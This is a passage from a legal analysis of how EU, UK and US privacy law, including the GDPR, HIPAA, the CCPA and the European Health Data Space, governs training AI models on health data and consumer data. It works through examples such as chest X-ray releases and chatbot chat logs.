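During development, the developer must prevent people from extracting such data from the model. It must also test the model, add output filters, and show that the model resists state-of-the-art privacy attacks, which are attempts to recover training data. For instance, testers could give the model the first half of Keller's post and see whether it produces the rest.

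Whoever operates the model as part of an AI system must constantly monitor its output. If a chatbot tells a stranger that Brandt has had chemotherapy, the operator must act immediately, for example by updating the filters or blocking certain prompts. In the longer term, the operator should also consider "unlearning" (removing the influence of particular data from a trained model) or another method with the same effect. The EDPB expects all these measures to be checked regularly to make sure they work, and improved as the technology improves.

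### A training run compared with a search engine

Search engines and AI developers collect data in much the same way. Their software automatically copies pages that other people have published, including pages that mention someone's illness, and neither kind of operator can realistically ask everyone for consent first. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) was concerned that a search on someone's name could assemble scattered pages into a profile, and a chatbot can do something similar when a user asks about a person by name.

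After that, the search engine and the developer's model differ, partly in the developer's favour. A search for Brandt's name could bring up Keller's post every time, whereas a model trained on it once among billions of others will probably never repeat it. But a search engine also helps people find the page, and the CJEU weighed that public interest against privacy. The public interest argument is weaker for a model that never refers anyone to the forum.

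According to Privacy World, a blog of the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, a more serious difference is that a search engine can remove a result at one person's request, and that person can verify the removal. If Brandt complains after training, the developer can delete the post from its dataset and leave it out of the next model, but it can only filter the existing model's output. The blog objects that the EDPB has adopted the flexibility of *GC and Others* without the verifiable removal on request that justified it.

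The EDPB partly compensates for this by requiring precautions before anyone complains, whereas the search engine could wait for a request. According to heise online's *Cologne ruling*, the Cologne court that refused to stop Meta's AI training was more lenient. It treated users' own public posts as manifestly made public, and thought the prohibition would apply to data about other people only once those people asked for its removal. It would refer this last point to the CJEU in a full trial.

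*GC and Others* also left open which Article 9 exception Google was using, and the draft has the same gap. European Law Blog's *GC & others vs CNIL and Google* (2019) found it surprising that nobody had ever settled the question. Brandt's chemotherapy raises it for an AI developer too, since he neither consented nor published the information. The EDPB's section on sensitive data also doesn't discuss *Russmedia* or the 2023 rule on mixed datasets. A developer could argue that both cases are different, because Meta linked the data to users' accounts and the marketplace published the advertisements itself. That argument seems respectable, but the CJEU hasn't ruled on it yet. The exception that EU governments want to add to the GDPR would put developers in a stronger legal position.

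### Filters that cannot guarantee a result

Privacy World also argues that the draft imposes duties that only a well-informed developer could perform. The EDPB admits that a scraper may not know what it has collected, but expects it to filter out particular categories beforehand. It also relies on output filters, which hide personal data without removing it, even though it admits that developers can't easily delete such data from a trained model. In the blog's view, the draft would make developers document their diligence more than reduce the harm.

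This criticism is mostly fair, though it may make the draft sound more absolute than it is. The draft limits the measures to the state of the art and the developer's own capabilities, and it treats unlearning as something to consider, not a condition for releasing a model. It is stricter about proof, because the developer must demonstrate that its measures are "effective". A developer that lets 2,000 health posts through can't know whether a regulator will consider a 99% success rate effective or treat the remaining posts as a failure.

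The third condition may also become harder to meet. It depends on developers struggling to tell whether a dataset contains sensitive data, but language models can now flag posts that mention someone's health, even without an obvious keyword. As this becomes cheaper, a developer that relies on a list of medical terms will find it harder to claim that it could not have known about Keller's post.

Scraping news sites can also collect data about criminal convictions and offences, which Article 10 of the GDPR restricts separately. Private companies may use this data only under official control or where a law with appropriate safeguards authorises it. The CJEU held in *GC and Others* that Article 10 covers reports of an investigation or trial, whether or not the proceedings showed that the person committed the offence. The court applied the same request-based approach to those reports as to health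 data. The four conditions in the EDPB's draft mention only special-category data, so a developer that scrapes a local newspaper's court pages can't be sure it can rely on them.

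## Using medical records and research data

In the EU, a developer that wants to train on hospital records needs an exception in Article 9 of the GDPR that covers deliberate use. The EDPB's draft gives scrapers leeway only for health data they collect by accident. In the United States, the developer has to start with the health-privacy statutes, because the CCPA exempts most patient records.

### Three routes through Article 9

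The GDPR offers three main routes:

- Explicit consent, under Article 9(2)(a). The patient expressly agrees to the use of their health data, for example in a signed statement.
- Scientific research, under Article 9(2)(j), with the safeguards that Article 89 requires.
- Public interest. Article 9(2)(g) covers reasons of substantial public interest, and Article 9(2)(i) covers public health, such as monitoring an epidemic.

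The research and public-interest exceptions apply only if a separate EU or national law authorises the use. One such law, Section 27 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, lets a controller use health data for research without consent if the research requires it and the controller's interests substantially outweigh the patient's. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes*, a draft adopted for consultation in April 2026, point to similar laws in Denmark, Finland, France, Iceland, Italy and Sweden, though the board has not analysed any of them. Countries may also set extra conditions for health, genetic and biometric data, so a project that is lawful in one member state may need another approval in a different one.

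A university hospital can often use a public task laid down in law as its legal basis under Article 6. A private company can too if the law covers its activities; otherwise it will probably rely on legitimate interests. The EDPB would often let the company give research "significant weight" in the balancing test, whether or not the research is for profit.

Article 89 requires safeguards whatever the legal basis. Researchers must use anonymous data if that is enough for the study, and pseudonymised data if it isn't. They may work with names and other direct identifiers only if the study strictly needs them. The EDPB also suggests safeguards such as ethical review, secure computing environments, penalties for re-identification and an unconditional right to object. It warns researchers against implying to people that their data will be anonymous if it will only be pseudonymised.

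### Six factors that make a project research

The GDPR does not define scientific research. The EDPB proposes six factors for recognising it:

- Method: the team works systematically, for example by testing a hypothesis under a research plan.
- Ethics: it follows the ethical standards of its field.
- Verifiability: other people can criticise its methods and conclusions, normally through peer review, and it shares its results, within the limits of trade secrets and intellectual property.
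- Independence: qualified researchers choose their own questions and methods, and are free to publish.
- Aim: the project should add to society's general knowledge and wellbeing, even if it also serves a commercial interest.
- Contribution: it could add to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in a new way.

The EDPB presumes that a project meeting all six criteria is research. A project that meets only some of them may still qualify, but the controller has to justify calling it research.

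### When a commercial model qualifies

In one of the EDPB's examples, an AI start-up and a university study bias in generative models. An ethics board of independent experts reviews the project, the researchers choose their own methods, and the partners publish a peer-reviewed paper. The project counts as research even though the start-up may use the results commercially. In another example, a retailer analyses its customers' purchases to plan its marketing. This doesn't count as research, because the retailer's own marketing staff do the work and nobody outside the company sees the results.

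Many medical AI projects fall between these examples. Suppose a company trains a model to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays. It has a good claim to be doing research if radiologists and machine-learning researchers write a protocol, an ethics committee approves it, and the team publishes how well the model performed, including where it failed. The company could probably keep the trained model secret. If its engineers later retrain the product every month on the latest scans and publish nothing, that retraining would be much harder to defend as research.

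A project can therefore stop being research partway through. The EDPB describes a drug company that studies lymphoma treatment in a consortium with hospitals. Once the joint research ends, the company starts developing a product alone and becomes an independent controller for that use of the data.

### Replies to the draft

The privacy think tank CIPL (2026) broadly welcomed the draft because countries still interpret the research rules differently. The Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald's *What counts as ‘scientific research’ under the GDPR?* warns that some of the six factors may make it harder for commercial research to qualify.

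Privacy Next, which also responded to the consultation, objects to the sources of the EDPB's factors. Recital 159 of the GDPR calls for a broad interpretation of research that includes technological development and privately funded work. Privacy Next considers this a deliberate choice by the legislature and argues that any interpretation should start from the recital. The EDPB instead took much of its list from other sources, including a European code of conduct for research integrity and an OECD manual on research statistics.

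The objection is strongest on independence, because a company normally decides what its researchers study and may want to approve what they publish, even when the science is good. But the recital can't mean that all product development is research, or a company could avoid the ordinary limits on reusing data by calling its engineering work research. A project may also miss a factor on the EDPB's list and still qualify. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal contains its own description of scientific research, so the legislature may settle part of the dispute.

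### Broad and dynamic consent

Consent normally has to be specific, which is difficult for a hospital that wants to build a research database before anyone has designed the studies. The EDPB would let the hospital ask for broad consent to research in a defined area, such as cancer or criminology. Consent to "scientific research" alone would be too vague.

To make up for the missing detail, the hospital should publish information about each project as it begins and offer people a way to receive updates. It should also consider further safeguards, such as an oversight body or an expiry date for the consent. The EDPB's *Scientific research* (2026), a short summary of the draft, describes a network of university hospitals that pools pseudonymised patient data from various medical disciplines. An ethics committee reviews every project, and the consent lasts five years. After that, the hospitals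 may keep using the data they already have for a set period but must ask again before adding data from new treatment.

Under dynamic consent, researchers ask participants for consent again whenever a new project or stage begins. This suits long studies in which they see the participants regularly. Researchers can also combine dynamic consent with broad consent. For example, a hospital with broad consent for cancer research would have to ask its patients again before using their scans in a study of dementia.

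A company could in principle train a commercial model on data that patients gave under broad consent, as long as the training is research, falls within the area they agreed to and matches their reasonable expectations. If patients agreed to cancer research, a tumour detector might meet these conditions, but a general medical chatbot probably wouldn't, even if cancer patients used it.

Research ethics or trial law also requires patients in a clinical trial to sign a form agreeing to take part. Signing that form does not by itself count as consent under the GDPR. A hospital may put both requests on one sheet of paper, but patients must be able to tell them apart. The hospital also can't make treatment conditional on agreeing to unrelated research.

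### Reusing records that already exist

Hospitals created most of their records to treat patients. Under Article 5 of the GDPR, a controller that reuses data for scientific research may presume the new purpose is compatible with the original one and skip the usual compatibility test. The presumption also covers a hospital that passes records to another organisation for that organisation's own research.

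However, it doesn't replace the legal basis or the Article 9 exception. If patients consented to a single study, a second study that goes beyond their consent needs either new consent or another basis.

The presumption doesn't cover a change from research to ordinary product development, so a company that obtained scans for research must carry out the compatibility test before using them to develop a product. This matters more for AI than for most research, because a company often wants to use the dataset from a published study to build the next version of its product.

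### The European Health Data Space

From 2029, researchers and companies will have another way to obtain health data. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025) creates the European Health Data Space (EHDS). Its rules on "secondary use", meaning use for purposes other than treating the patient, require hospitals and other holders to make data available to applicants with a permit. Individual researchers and businesses with fewer than ten staff are normally exempt.

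Anyone, including a company, may apply for a permit. Qualifying purposes include health research that benefits patients or health professionals, and the regulation expressly extends this to the "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms", including AI systems. It prohibits other uses, such as setting insurance premiums, deciding on job offers or advertising.

An applicant describes the data, the intended use, the expected benefit and the people who will have access. A national health data access body then decides, normally within three months. The hospital has three months to supply the data, and the access body has another two to make it available. A developer could therefore wait eight months, or 14 if the body extends both three-month periods to six. The body can also set a longer period for making the data available.

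The developer does not receive a copy of the patients' records. It works in a secure processing environment, a computer system that lets only the people named in the permit see the data and logs what they do. The access body supplies anonymous data unless the applicant shows that it needs pseudonymised data. Users may download only non-personal data, so a developer would have to satisfy the access body that its trained model contains no personal data before taking it out. This could be difficult if the model has memorised parts of patients' records.

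Users may not try to re-identify anyone. The maximum fine for doing so is €20 million or, for a company, 4% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Users must also publish their results within 18 months of finishing, though the access body can allow longer.

Patients can opt out of secondary use at any time without giving a reason, and can change their minds later. The opt-out applies only to permits that an access body approves afterwards. A permit can last ten years and be extended once by up to ten more, so a patient who opts out after a project is approved may remain in its data for years. Member states may also let bodies with public-health tasks use the data of people who have opted out, for certain public purposes and under strict conditions.

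The regulation is already in force, but most of it does not apply yet:

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2027 | The regulation's general provisions; member states must have named their access bodies |
| 26 March 2029 | Permits, secure environments and the opt-out, for most kinds of data, including electronic health records |
| 26 March 2031 | The same rules for genetic and other molecular data, clinical trials, health research cohorts, and social, environmental and behavioural factors that affect health |

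The Commission is still working on the details. *EU-Kommission*, on the German research-data site forschungsdaten.info, reports that the Commission has asked for comments on technical requirements for HealthData@EU, the network that will link the national systems. A developer that wants hospital data in 2026 has to use the existing routes.

### HIPAA authorisation and its two deidentification methods

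The main US federal law on medical records is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). It applies to health insurers, most healthcare providers, and the contractors that handle patient information for them. It normally doesn't cover a fitness app that people download for themselves.

A hospital that wants to give identifiable records to an AI company usually needs each patient's written authorisation. The form has to specify the information, the recipient, the purpose and when the permission expires. For research, an ethics or privacy board can waive this requirement if the risk to privacy is minimal and the study could not practically be done without the waiver.

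HIPAA stops applying once the hospital deidentifies the records, which it can do by either of two methods. Under the Safe Harbor method, it removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, full-face photographs, record numbers, all parts of dates except the year, and most locations smaller than a state. It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. According to the law firm BCLP, only "clear and direct" knowledge counts under federal guidance. Under the expert determination method, a specialist in statistics concludes that the risk of identification is very small and documents the analysis.

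Safe Harbor is mostly a checklist, so data can meet its requirements and still be personal data under the GDPR. For example, a record of a 34-year-old man treated in Wyoming in 2021 for a cancer that affects a handful of Americans each year contains none of the 18 identifiers, but his neighbours might recognise him from it.

### California's exemptions for medical and research data

California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act (CMIA) bars healthcare providers, health plans and their contractors from disclosing medical information without the patient's authorisation, unless an exception applies. It also covers some businesses that HIPAA doesn't, such as the makers of certain mental-health apps. One exception lets providers disclose records for genuine research to clinical investigators, healthcare research organisations and nonprofit institutions, among others, as long as the recipients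 don't reveal who the patients are. A software company with no research programme would struggle to qualify as one of these recipients.

The CCPA largely leaves this area alone. Section 1798.146 of the Civil Code, which FindLaw reproduces, exempts:

- medical information under the CMIA, and health information that HIPAA protects;
- healthcare providers and other organisations subject to those laws, to the extent that they handle patient information in the same way as that protected information;
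- patient information that someone has deidentified under HIPAA's rules;
- information that someone collects, uses or discloses in research that follows the applicable ethics and privacy rules, including clinical trials.

These exemptions depend on where the data came from and how the holder treats it, so health information is not automatically exempt. If a customer tells a retailer's AI shopping assistant about her diabetes, the retailer can't rely on the medical exemptions when it trains a model on the conversation.

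The CCPA's exemption for deidentified patient data dates from 2020. The IAPP explains that the CCPA's definition of deidentified information had not matched HIPAA's, which left hospitals and their customers unsure which to follow. A hospital can now follow HIPAA's standard. If someone re-identifies the data, the exemption ends and the privacy laws apply again.

### The ban on re-identifying patients

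The California Civil Code's *Section 1798.148* (2023) prohibits any "business or other person" from re-identifying the exempt patient data or trying to, so it applies to more than the businesses the CCPA normally covers. The section makes five exceptions: treatment, payment and healthcare operations by or for organisations that HIPAA covers; public health; research under the federal rules on human subjects; testing of the deidentification; and anything else the law requires.

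An AI developer can use the testing exception to check whether its model can reveal the identity of a patient in its training data, but only under a contract with the lawful holder of the data. In the contract, the holder must commission the test, ban any other use of the re-identified information, and require its return or destruction afterwards. A developer that runs such a test on its own initiative risks breaking the ban on re-identification.

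Since January 2021, contracts to sell or license deidentified patient data have also had to include three terms, or substantially similar ones, whenever one party lives or does business in California:

- a statement that the data includes deidentified patient information;
- a statement that the buyer or licensee may not re-identify it or try to;
- a requirement that the buyer or licensee pass the data on only to people whose contracts contain the same or stricter restrictions, unless the law requires otherwise.

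An article on Mondaq notes that this rule, too, applies to a "person", a wider term than "business". A nonprofit hospital may therefore have to include the terms even though most of the CCPA does not apply to it. The California Legislature's *CA AB713*, the bill that introduced these rules, also requires businesses that sell or disclose deidentified patient information to state publicly that they do so and which method they used to deidentify it.

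### Clinical photographs in LAION-5B

In September 2022, Ars Technica reported that a California artist who uses the name Lapine had found two photographs of her face in LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion links to captioned images that developers have used to train image generators. Her doctor had taken the photographs in 2013 while treating her for a genetic condition. She had signed a form that allowed their use only in her medical file.

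The doctor died in 2018, and Lapine suspected that the pictures left his practice after that. LAION, the German nonprofit that made the list, replied that it did not host any images and that the best remedy was to ask the hosting website to remove them.

HIPAA and the CMIA deal mainly with the medical practice and whoever obtained the pictures from it. Neither law covers a crawler that finds a photograph on an unrelated website years later. The GDPR offers more protection because LAION is based in the EU, the photographs contain health data, and Lapine never made them public herself. But she found them only because another group had built a search tool for the dataset, and few patients would think to look.

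### Two British cases

The other two cases arose in the National Health Service (NHS), under UK law. In 2015, the Royal Free hospital trust in London gave Google's AI company DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test Streams, an app that warns doctors about acute kidney injury. Streams applied an existing NHS formula and was not trained on the records, but the case is relevant to training data because the dispute was about using patients' records to develop software.

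The UK's Information Commissioner ruled in July 2017 that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act 1998, which then implemented EU law. The trust had not adequately informed patients, who would not have expected this use of their records. It had relied on patients' implied consent to the sharing of records for their own care, but most of the 1.6 million patients had no kidney injury, and the trust was still testing the app. The commissioner required the trust to sign undertakings but did not fine it. A later claim for compensation on behalf of the patients failed, most recently in the Court of Appeal in December 2024.

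Researchers trained an AI model called Foresight on deidentified records of some 57 million people in England to predict patients' future health from their medical histories. They worked inside NHS England's secure environment, and NHS England had approved the project for COVID-19 research. In 2025 a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners objected that family doctors had supplied their patients' data for pandemic research and had not known it was being used to train an AI model. NHS England paused the project that June.

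The doctors had a legal interest in the matter because, under current UK law, each family practice is the controller of the records it holds on its patients (Ali, *Data sovereignty and stewardship*, 2026). The model's value is also disputed. *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), by medConfidential, a campaign group for patient confidentiality, claims that there is no evidence of success for a flagship model trained on patient records, apparently Foresight, even in the model's own preprint.

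The secure environment addressed the risk of records leaking, but the doctors objected to the purpose the records were used for. The EHDS could face the same complaint because it will also let companies train models on records held in secure environments. Its opt-out and public list of permits should help if patients hear about them.

### A worked example with 50,000 chest X-rays

Suppose two hospitals, one in Leipzig and one in Sacramento, each want to give AI developers 50,000 chest X-rays from different patients, together with the radiologists' reports. Neither has asked the patients for consent.

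Both hospitals first delete names, dates and record numbers from the image files and run software over the reports to remove identifying details. If each report contains four such details on average, there are 200,000 in total. Software that catches 99.5% of them misses 1,000, which could affect up to 1,000 patients.

The images also pose a privacy risk. In 2022, Packhäuser and colleagues showed in *Scientific Reports* that a neural network could determine with more than 95% accuracy whether two chest X-rays came from the same person. Someone who already had a named X-ray of a patient could use such a network to look for that patient in the dataset. Searching a whole collection is harder than comparing two images, since an error rate of 1% would produce about 500 false matches among 50,000 images. Comparing age, sex and the text of the report would rule out many of those.

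**Open release.** The Leipzig hospital could publish the files freely if they were anonymous, but they probably aren't, because someone who has another X-ray of the same patient could download the files and find the match. If the files are still personal data, section 27 of the German act lets researchers publish them only with consent or where publication is indispensable for presenting research on events of contemporary history. The history exception doesn't cover an X-ray collection, so the hospital would need the patients' consent.

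The Sacramento hospital has an easier standard to meet under HIPAA, though 1,000 leftover names and dates would disqualify the reports from the Safe Harbor method. The hospital would have to check the reports again or find an expert willing to certify that the risk of identifying patients is very small. Even then, an ordinary Creative Commons licence would not include California's three contract terms. The hospital would need a custom licence that each person must accept to download the files, so the release would no longer be fully open.

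**Credentialed access** is how researchers obtain MIMIC, a family of hospital datasets from Boston that includes chest X-rays. They prove who they are, complete training in research ethics, and sign an agreement not to identify patients or share the files. Then they download a copy.

This is probably the best choice for the Sacramento hospital. It can put California's three terms in the agreement, and users can report any leftover names they find. The Leipzig hospital would probably still be disclosing personal data, since a signed promise alone doesn't make the files anonymous for the recipient. The hospital would need a research law that covers the disclosure, and the recipient would need its own legal basis and Article 9 exception. Sending copies abroad would also bring in the GDPR's transfer rules. German state hospital laws may impose further conditions.

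In a **secure environment**, developers work with the data where it is held, and the hospital checks what they take out. If someone finds one of the 1,000 missed details, the hospital can delete it from the only copy. It can also stop developers from bringing in other X-rays to compare. This is the strongest option for the Leipzig hospital, though it still needs a research law and an approved purpose. The Sacramento hospital could also use it, and might include some identifiable details if a review board waived authorisation.

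| | Leipzig: GDPR and German law | Sacramento: HIPAA and California law |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | Only if the files are anonymous to everyone, which is unlikely, or patients consent to publication | Possible after deidentification, but a standard open licence lacks the required terms |
| Credentialed access | Possible for research if a law covers the disclosure; recipients usually need their own legal basis | Workable after deidentification, with the three terms in the agreement |
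| Secure environment | Easiest to justify, but still needs a research law | Allowed; may include identifiable data with authorisation or a waiver |

The extra protection makes the work less convenient for developers. They can train a small X-ray classifier inside a hospital's system, but a large model may need more computing power than the hospital has. If the Leipzig hospital can't supply it, developers could train their models on data from patients who agreed to that use, and the hospital could let them test the finished models on its X-rays inside its system.

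## Using consumers' information for training in California

Outside the CCPA's exemptions for medical and research data, a business may train a model on Californians' information only if the training is reasonably necessary and proportionate to a purpose that people would expect, or to a compatible purpose that the business has disclosed. This test comes from section 1798.100(c) of the Civil Code, which Greenberg Traurig's *California Consumer Privacy Act* reproduces. Section 7002 of the CCPA regulations explains how to apply the test but doesn't mention AI training, so developers have to work from general factors and a few examples.

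### What consumers reasonably expect

The California Privacy Protection Agency lists five factors for judging what people reasonably expect:

- The relationship between the consumer and the business. Someone who orders from a website expects the business to use their details to fill the order.
- The type, nature and amount of information. Someone who registers a fingerprint to unlock a device expects the business to use it only for that.
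- The source of the information and the method of collecting or processing it. People who give details to one product may not expect the business to use them for a different one.
- How specific, explicit, prominent and clear the business's disclosures were. If a pop-up asks for a phone number to verify logins, people don't expect marketing calls.
- How apparent the involvement of other companies is. Online shoppers expect a retailer to give their address to a delivery firm, but perhaps not to a company whose role they can't see.

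If people would not have expected training, the business can still argue that training is a compatible purpose, provided that it has disclosed that purpose. The agency considers how strongly the new purpose is linked to what people expected when the business collected their information. For example, using information to repair errors in a service that someone requested is strongly linked to providing that service.

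It also matters whether the new purpose is one of the "business purposes" listed in section 1798.140. These include resisting fraud, internal research for technological development, and improving the business's own products. An article on JD Supra suggests that a listed purpose is more likely to be compatible, but that this still depends on the facts.

### When a new purpose requires consent

A business must get consent before it uses personal information for a purpose that is neither expected nor compatible. If the purpose is incompatible with the one it disclosed, the business must also give people a new notice, but the notice doesn't replace consent.

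Even when consumers consent, a business's use of their information must be proportionate to its purpose. The business must consider the minimum information it needs, the possible harm to consumers, and any safeguards, such as encryption or automatic deletion. A developer whose users have agreed to training on their chats might still have to remove phone numbers that contribute nothing to the model.

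When the agency first drafted section 7002 in 2022, a commentary on LexBlog criticized the draft for leaving unclear whether a law based on opt-outs now required opt-in consent for many secondary uses. The final version requires consent for some of them. Companies can argue that notice is enough, because the statute forbids using information for an incompatible purpose without notice. But section 1798.100(c) separately requires a compatible purpose, and the regulation binds businesses unless a court strikes it down.

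The rule is hardest to meet for businesses that have no relationship with the people in their data. Someone whose private messages leaked from a hacked server doesn't expect an AI company to train on those messages, and the company can rarely ask for consent. Most scraping avoids this problem only where the CCPA's exclusion for publicly available information applies.

### A photo-storage service trains a face recogniser

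Suppose a company has stored customers' photographs for ten years and now wants to train a face-recognition model to sell to shops. The agency gives an almost identical example of a weak link, in which a business collects information to provide cloud storage and then uses it to develop "an unrelated facial recognition service". This is the clearest of the three cases considered here, and the company needs consent. Adding a line to its privacy policy now won't change that, because compatibility depends on what customers expected when they uploaded their pictures.

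It is less clear whose consent would be enough. Section 7002 refers to the consumer whose information the business processes, and a wedding album shows many guests who have never used the service. On a strict reading, the company needs their consent too. It could avoid the problem by training only on pictures where everyone shown has consented, but it would have to find those pictures without first running face recognition on the guests.

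The result might be different if the model only grouped each customer's own pictures by person. Customers may expect a photo service to help them find pictures of their daughter, particularly if it advertised that feature when they signed up. The model would then be part of the storage service they requested, though the guests' expectations would still be a problem.

### A retailer trains a fraud detector

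A retailer that trains a model on its purchase records to detect stolen cards has a strong case that this use is compatible with the purpose for which it collected them. Resisting fraud is a listed business purpose, shoppers generally expect a shop to check payments, and the model protects the transactions for which they gave their details. The retailer should still disclose fraud prevention as a purpose, because it can't rely on a compatible purpose that it never disclosed.

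The business probably needs the amount, time, payment method and delivery address for each order. The full list of items, which might reveal a pregnancy or an illness, would be harder to justify unless tests showed that it made the detector noticeably better.

The case is weaker if the retailer licenses the detector to other companies, because customers who gave their details to one shop might not expect it to use those details to develop a commercial product. The retailer could argue that the purpose is still to prevent fraud, even if the fraud is elsewhere.

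### A chatbot company trains on its users' chats

The chatbot case is the most debatable. The company can point out that it uses the chats to improve the product people are using, and that product improvement and internal research are both listed purposes. But people use a chatbot to get answers, and some tell it things they have told nobody else. Training the next model also goes much further than fixing an error in the current one.

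The outcome probably depends mainly on what the company told users before they typed anything. If the sign-up screen says the company trains on chats and offers a switch to turn this off, the company can reasonably claim that users who leave the switch on expect training. A sentence deep in a long privacy policy is much weaker evidence of that expectation. If the company adds the screen in June, it can't use the screen to show what users expected in January, so it may need consent to train on the older chats.

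The purpose of the model matters too. A company that uses customers' chats to train a better chatbot stays close to the service they requested. If it uses the same chats to train a model that predicts which job applicants will resign, that model is a different product, and the company should ask for consent.

Even a prominent notice doesn't reach everyone whose information appears in a chat. A user who pastes in a colleague's email to get help with a reply supplies information about someone who may never have used the chatbot. The regulations don't explain how to judge the colleague's expectations. Removing names and contact details before training would reduce the problem and count as a safeguard.

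### California's list of sensitive information

Some personal information receives additional protection as "sensitive personal information". The agency's regulations list the following:

- social security, driver's licence, state identification and passport numbers;
- account logins, and financial account or card numbers together with the code or password needed to use them;
- precise geolocation;
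- racial or ethnic origin, citizenship or immigration status, religious or philosophical beliefs, and union membership;
- the contents of mail, email and text messages, unless the business is the intended recipient;
- genetic data;
- neural data;
- biometric information, when a business processes it to identify a consumer uniquely;
- information that a business collects and analyses about a consumer's health, sex life or sexual orientation;
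- information about consumers whom the business knows to be under 16, or whose age it wilfully disregards.

California's list of sensitive personal information overlaps with Article 9 of the GDPR, but it omits political opinions and adds passport numbers and precise location. California law never treats publicly available information as sensitive, however intimate it is.

The California Legislature's *SB 1223* (2024) added neural data to the CCPA's definition of sensitive personal information from January 2025. Neural data is information generated by measuring the activity of the central or peripheral nervous system, such as recordings from a headset that measures brain activity. A guess about someone's mood from their typing speed doesn't count, because the definition excludes anything inferred from nonneural information. The IAPP reports that some commentators praised the amendment, while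 others thought its wording was ambiguous and too weak.

A conversation with a chatbot isn't sensitive merely because it is a private message, since the company that runs the chatbot is the intended recipient. But the emails an AI assistant reads in a user's inbox are sensitive, because they were meant for the user.

### The right to limit, and why training often escapes it

Under section 1798.121, a consumer can tell a business to limit its use of their sensitive information to what an average customer would expect it to need for the goods or services they requested, plus certain permitted purposes. Because this is an opt-out, the business may use the information for other purposes that meet the purpose test until the consumer makes the request.

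The business must comply within 15 business days and tell the relevant service providers to do the same. It can't require people to verify their identity, and it must normally wait 12 months before asking them to change their minds.

The permitted purposes include security, resisting fraud, and maintaining or improving the business's own products. In one of the agency's examples, a car rental company uses a customer's driver's licence to test whether its software reads licences correctly. The copy of section 1798.121 in Justia's *2022 California Code* (2022) refers to only some of the listed business purposes and omits internal research for technological development. That purpose can therefore help a developer pass the purpose test, but it does not protect the developer from a request to limit.

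Some permitted purposes are narrow. For example, an employer may use workers' biometric information to control access to secure areas, but the agency states that this exception doesn't let the employer keep the information indefinitely or use it to develop commercial products.

For AI training, the most important exception covers sensitive information that a business processes for purposes other than inferring characteristics about a consumer. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she has diabetes, and the company trains a language model on the chat. The company wants to improve the model's answers, not to learn about her, so her request to limit the use of her sensitive information probably doesn't stop the training.

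The exception is less helpful to a company that trains a model to infer people's characteristics. For example, a retailer might use customers' health information to train a model that detects pregnancy from shopping habits. The exception refers to inferences about "a consumer", which could include the future shoppers whose pregnancies the model will detect, even if, as the retailer may argue, it infers nothing about the customers in the training data because it already knows which of them are pregnant. Including future shoppers fits the rule's purpose better, since otherwise a business could use sensitive information to build tools that make such inferences.

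So for most training, the purpose test protects sensitive information better than the right to limit does. The test applies whether or not anyone has made a request, and the more harm the information could cause, the harder it is for a business to show that using it is proportionate.

### How long a business may keep training data

Section 1798.100 requires a business to tell people how long it intends to keep each category of personal information, or how it will decide. The statute sets no fixed retention period, but the business may not keep the information for longer than is reasonably necessary for the purpose it disclosed.

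A chatbot company that keeps chats for 30 days to investigate abuse needs a separate justification for keeping a second copy for training, because the 30-day period doesn't automatically apply to that copy. It could probably keep the training copy while it builds and tests the model, and perhaps for some time afterwards to trace the causes of faults. "Future AI research" would be a poor justification because it has no clear end.

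The retention limit may also apply to the trained model. Personal information can exist in an AI system capable of outputting it, so a company that deletes its chats on schedule may still be retaining personal information if it keeps a model that can reproduce some of them. The regulations don't specify how to set a retention period for a model.

### A vendor with forty clients

Many companies send customer conversations to an AI vendor that acts as their service provider. The vendor may use a client's data to improve its service to that client, but not to provide services to others.

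The agency illustrates this limit with an email marketing firm. The firm may study how a client's customers respond to messages and use what it learns to improve the service it offers everyone, but it may not use the client's mailing list to send another client's advertisements. In a second example, a delivery company may learn to recognise faulty addresses from its clients' parcels, but may not compile the addresses and sell them to data brokers.

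Suppose a vendor runs customer-service chatbots for 40 shops. It can easily defend training a separate model for each shop on that shop's own conversations. If the vendor noticed that its software misread refund requests from one shop's customers, fixing the fault for all 40 shops would closely resemble the email firm's improvements.

The vendor exceeds the limit if it trains a general model on all the shops' conversations and sells the model to banks as a new product, because it has then used the shoppers' information for a service it provides to the banks rather than to the shops.

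A model shared by the same 40 shops is harder to classify. The vendor would argue that the model is an improvement it offers to every client, like the email firm's. But its contracts must forbid it to combine one client's personal information with information from other sources unless the CCPA or the regulations expressly permit this. The permission to improve services doesn't expressly mention combining. The vendor's argument also becomes much weaker if the model memorises a customer's address from one shop and reveals it to a customer of another. Removing personal details from the conversations before pooling them would make the arrangement safer.

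A service provider's contract has to be limited to specific purposes, so a term that lets the vendor train whatever models it likes doesn't meet that requirement. A vendor that trains a general model for its own benefit is therefore probably not acting as a service provider for that use, and the shop's disclosure of the data could count as a sale. If the vendor is itself a business under the CCPA, it must also pass the purpose test, which would be difficult because most shoppers don't know the vendor exists.

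### The same chats under the GDPR

Suppose a chatbot company has 100,000 chats from users in Berlin and 100,000 with the same content from users in San Diego. In each set, users discuss their own health in 4,000 chats and the health of another identifiable person in 1,000. Another 500 chats in each set come from people who turned off training. The company explained the training prominently at sign-up, and nobody consented to it.

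For the Berlin chats, the company would rely on legitimate interests. It could cite the Cologne ruling on Meta, but that case concerned public posts, and these chats are private. Even if the company passes the balancing test, it needs an Article 9 exception for the 5,000 chats about health. The users didn't make those chats public, and the EDPB's proposed leeway for sensitive data collected by accident applies to scraping, so the company should remove them. It could ask the 4,000 users who discussed their own health for explicit consent, but the other 1,000 discussed someone else's health and can't consent on that person's behalf.

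The company needs no legal basis for using the San Diego chats, but it must show that training is an expected or compatible purpose. If it does, no separate prohibition applies to the health chats, and the right to limit probably doesn't either, because the company isn't trying to infer anything about the users. It must still consider the possible harm when deciding whether including those chats is proportionate.

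The company should remove the 500 chats from people who turned off training from both sets. In Berlin, it can't count the opt-out setting as a safeguard and then ignore it. California gives people no general right to object to training, but someone who has turned it off plainly doesn't expect their chats to be used that way.

| | Berlin | San Diego |
|---|---|---|
| Chats collected | 100,000 | 100,000 |
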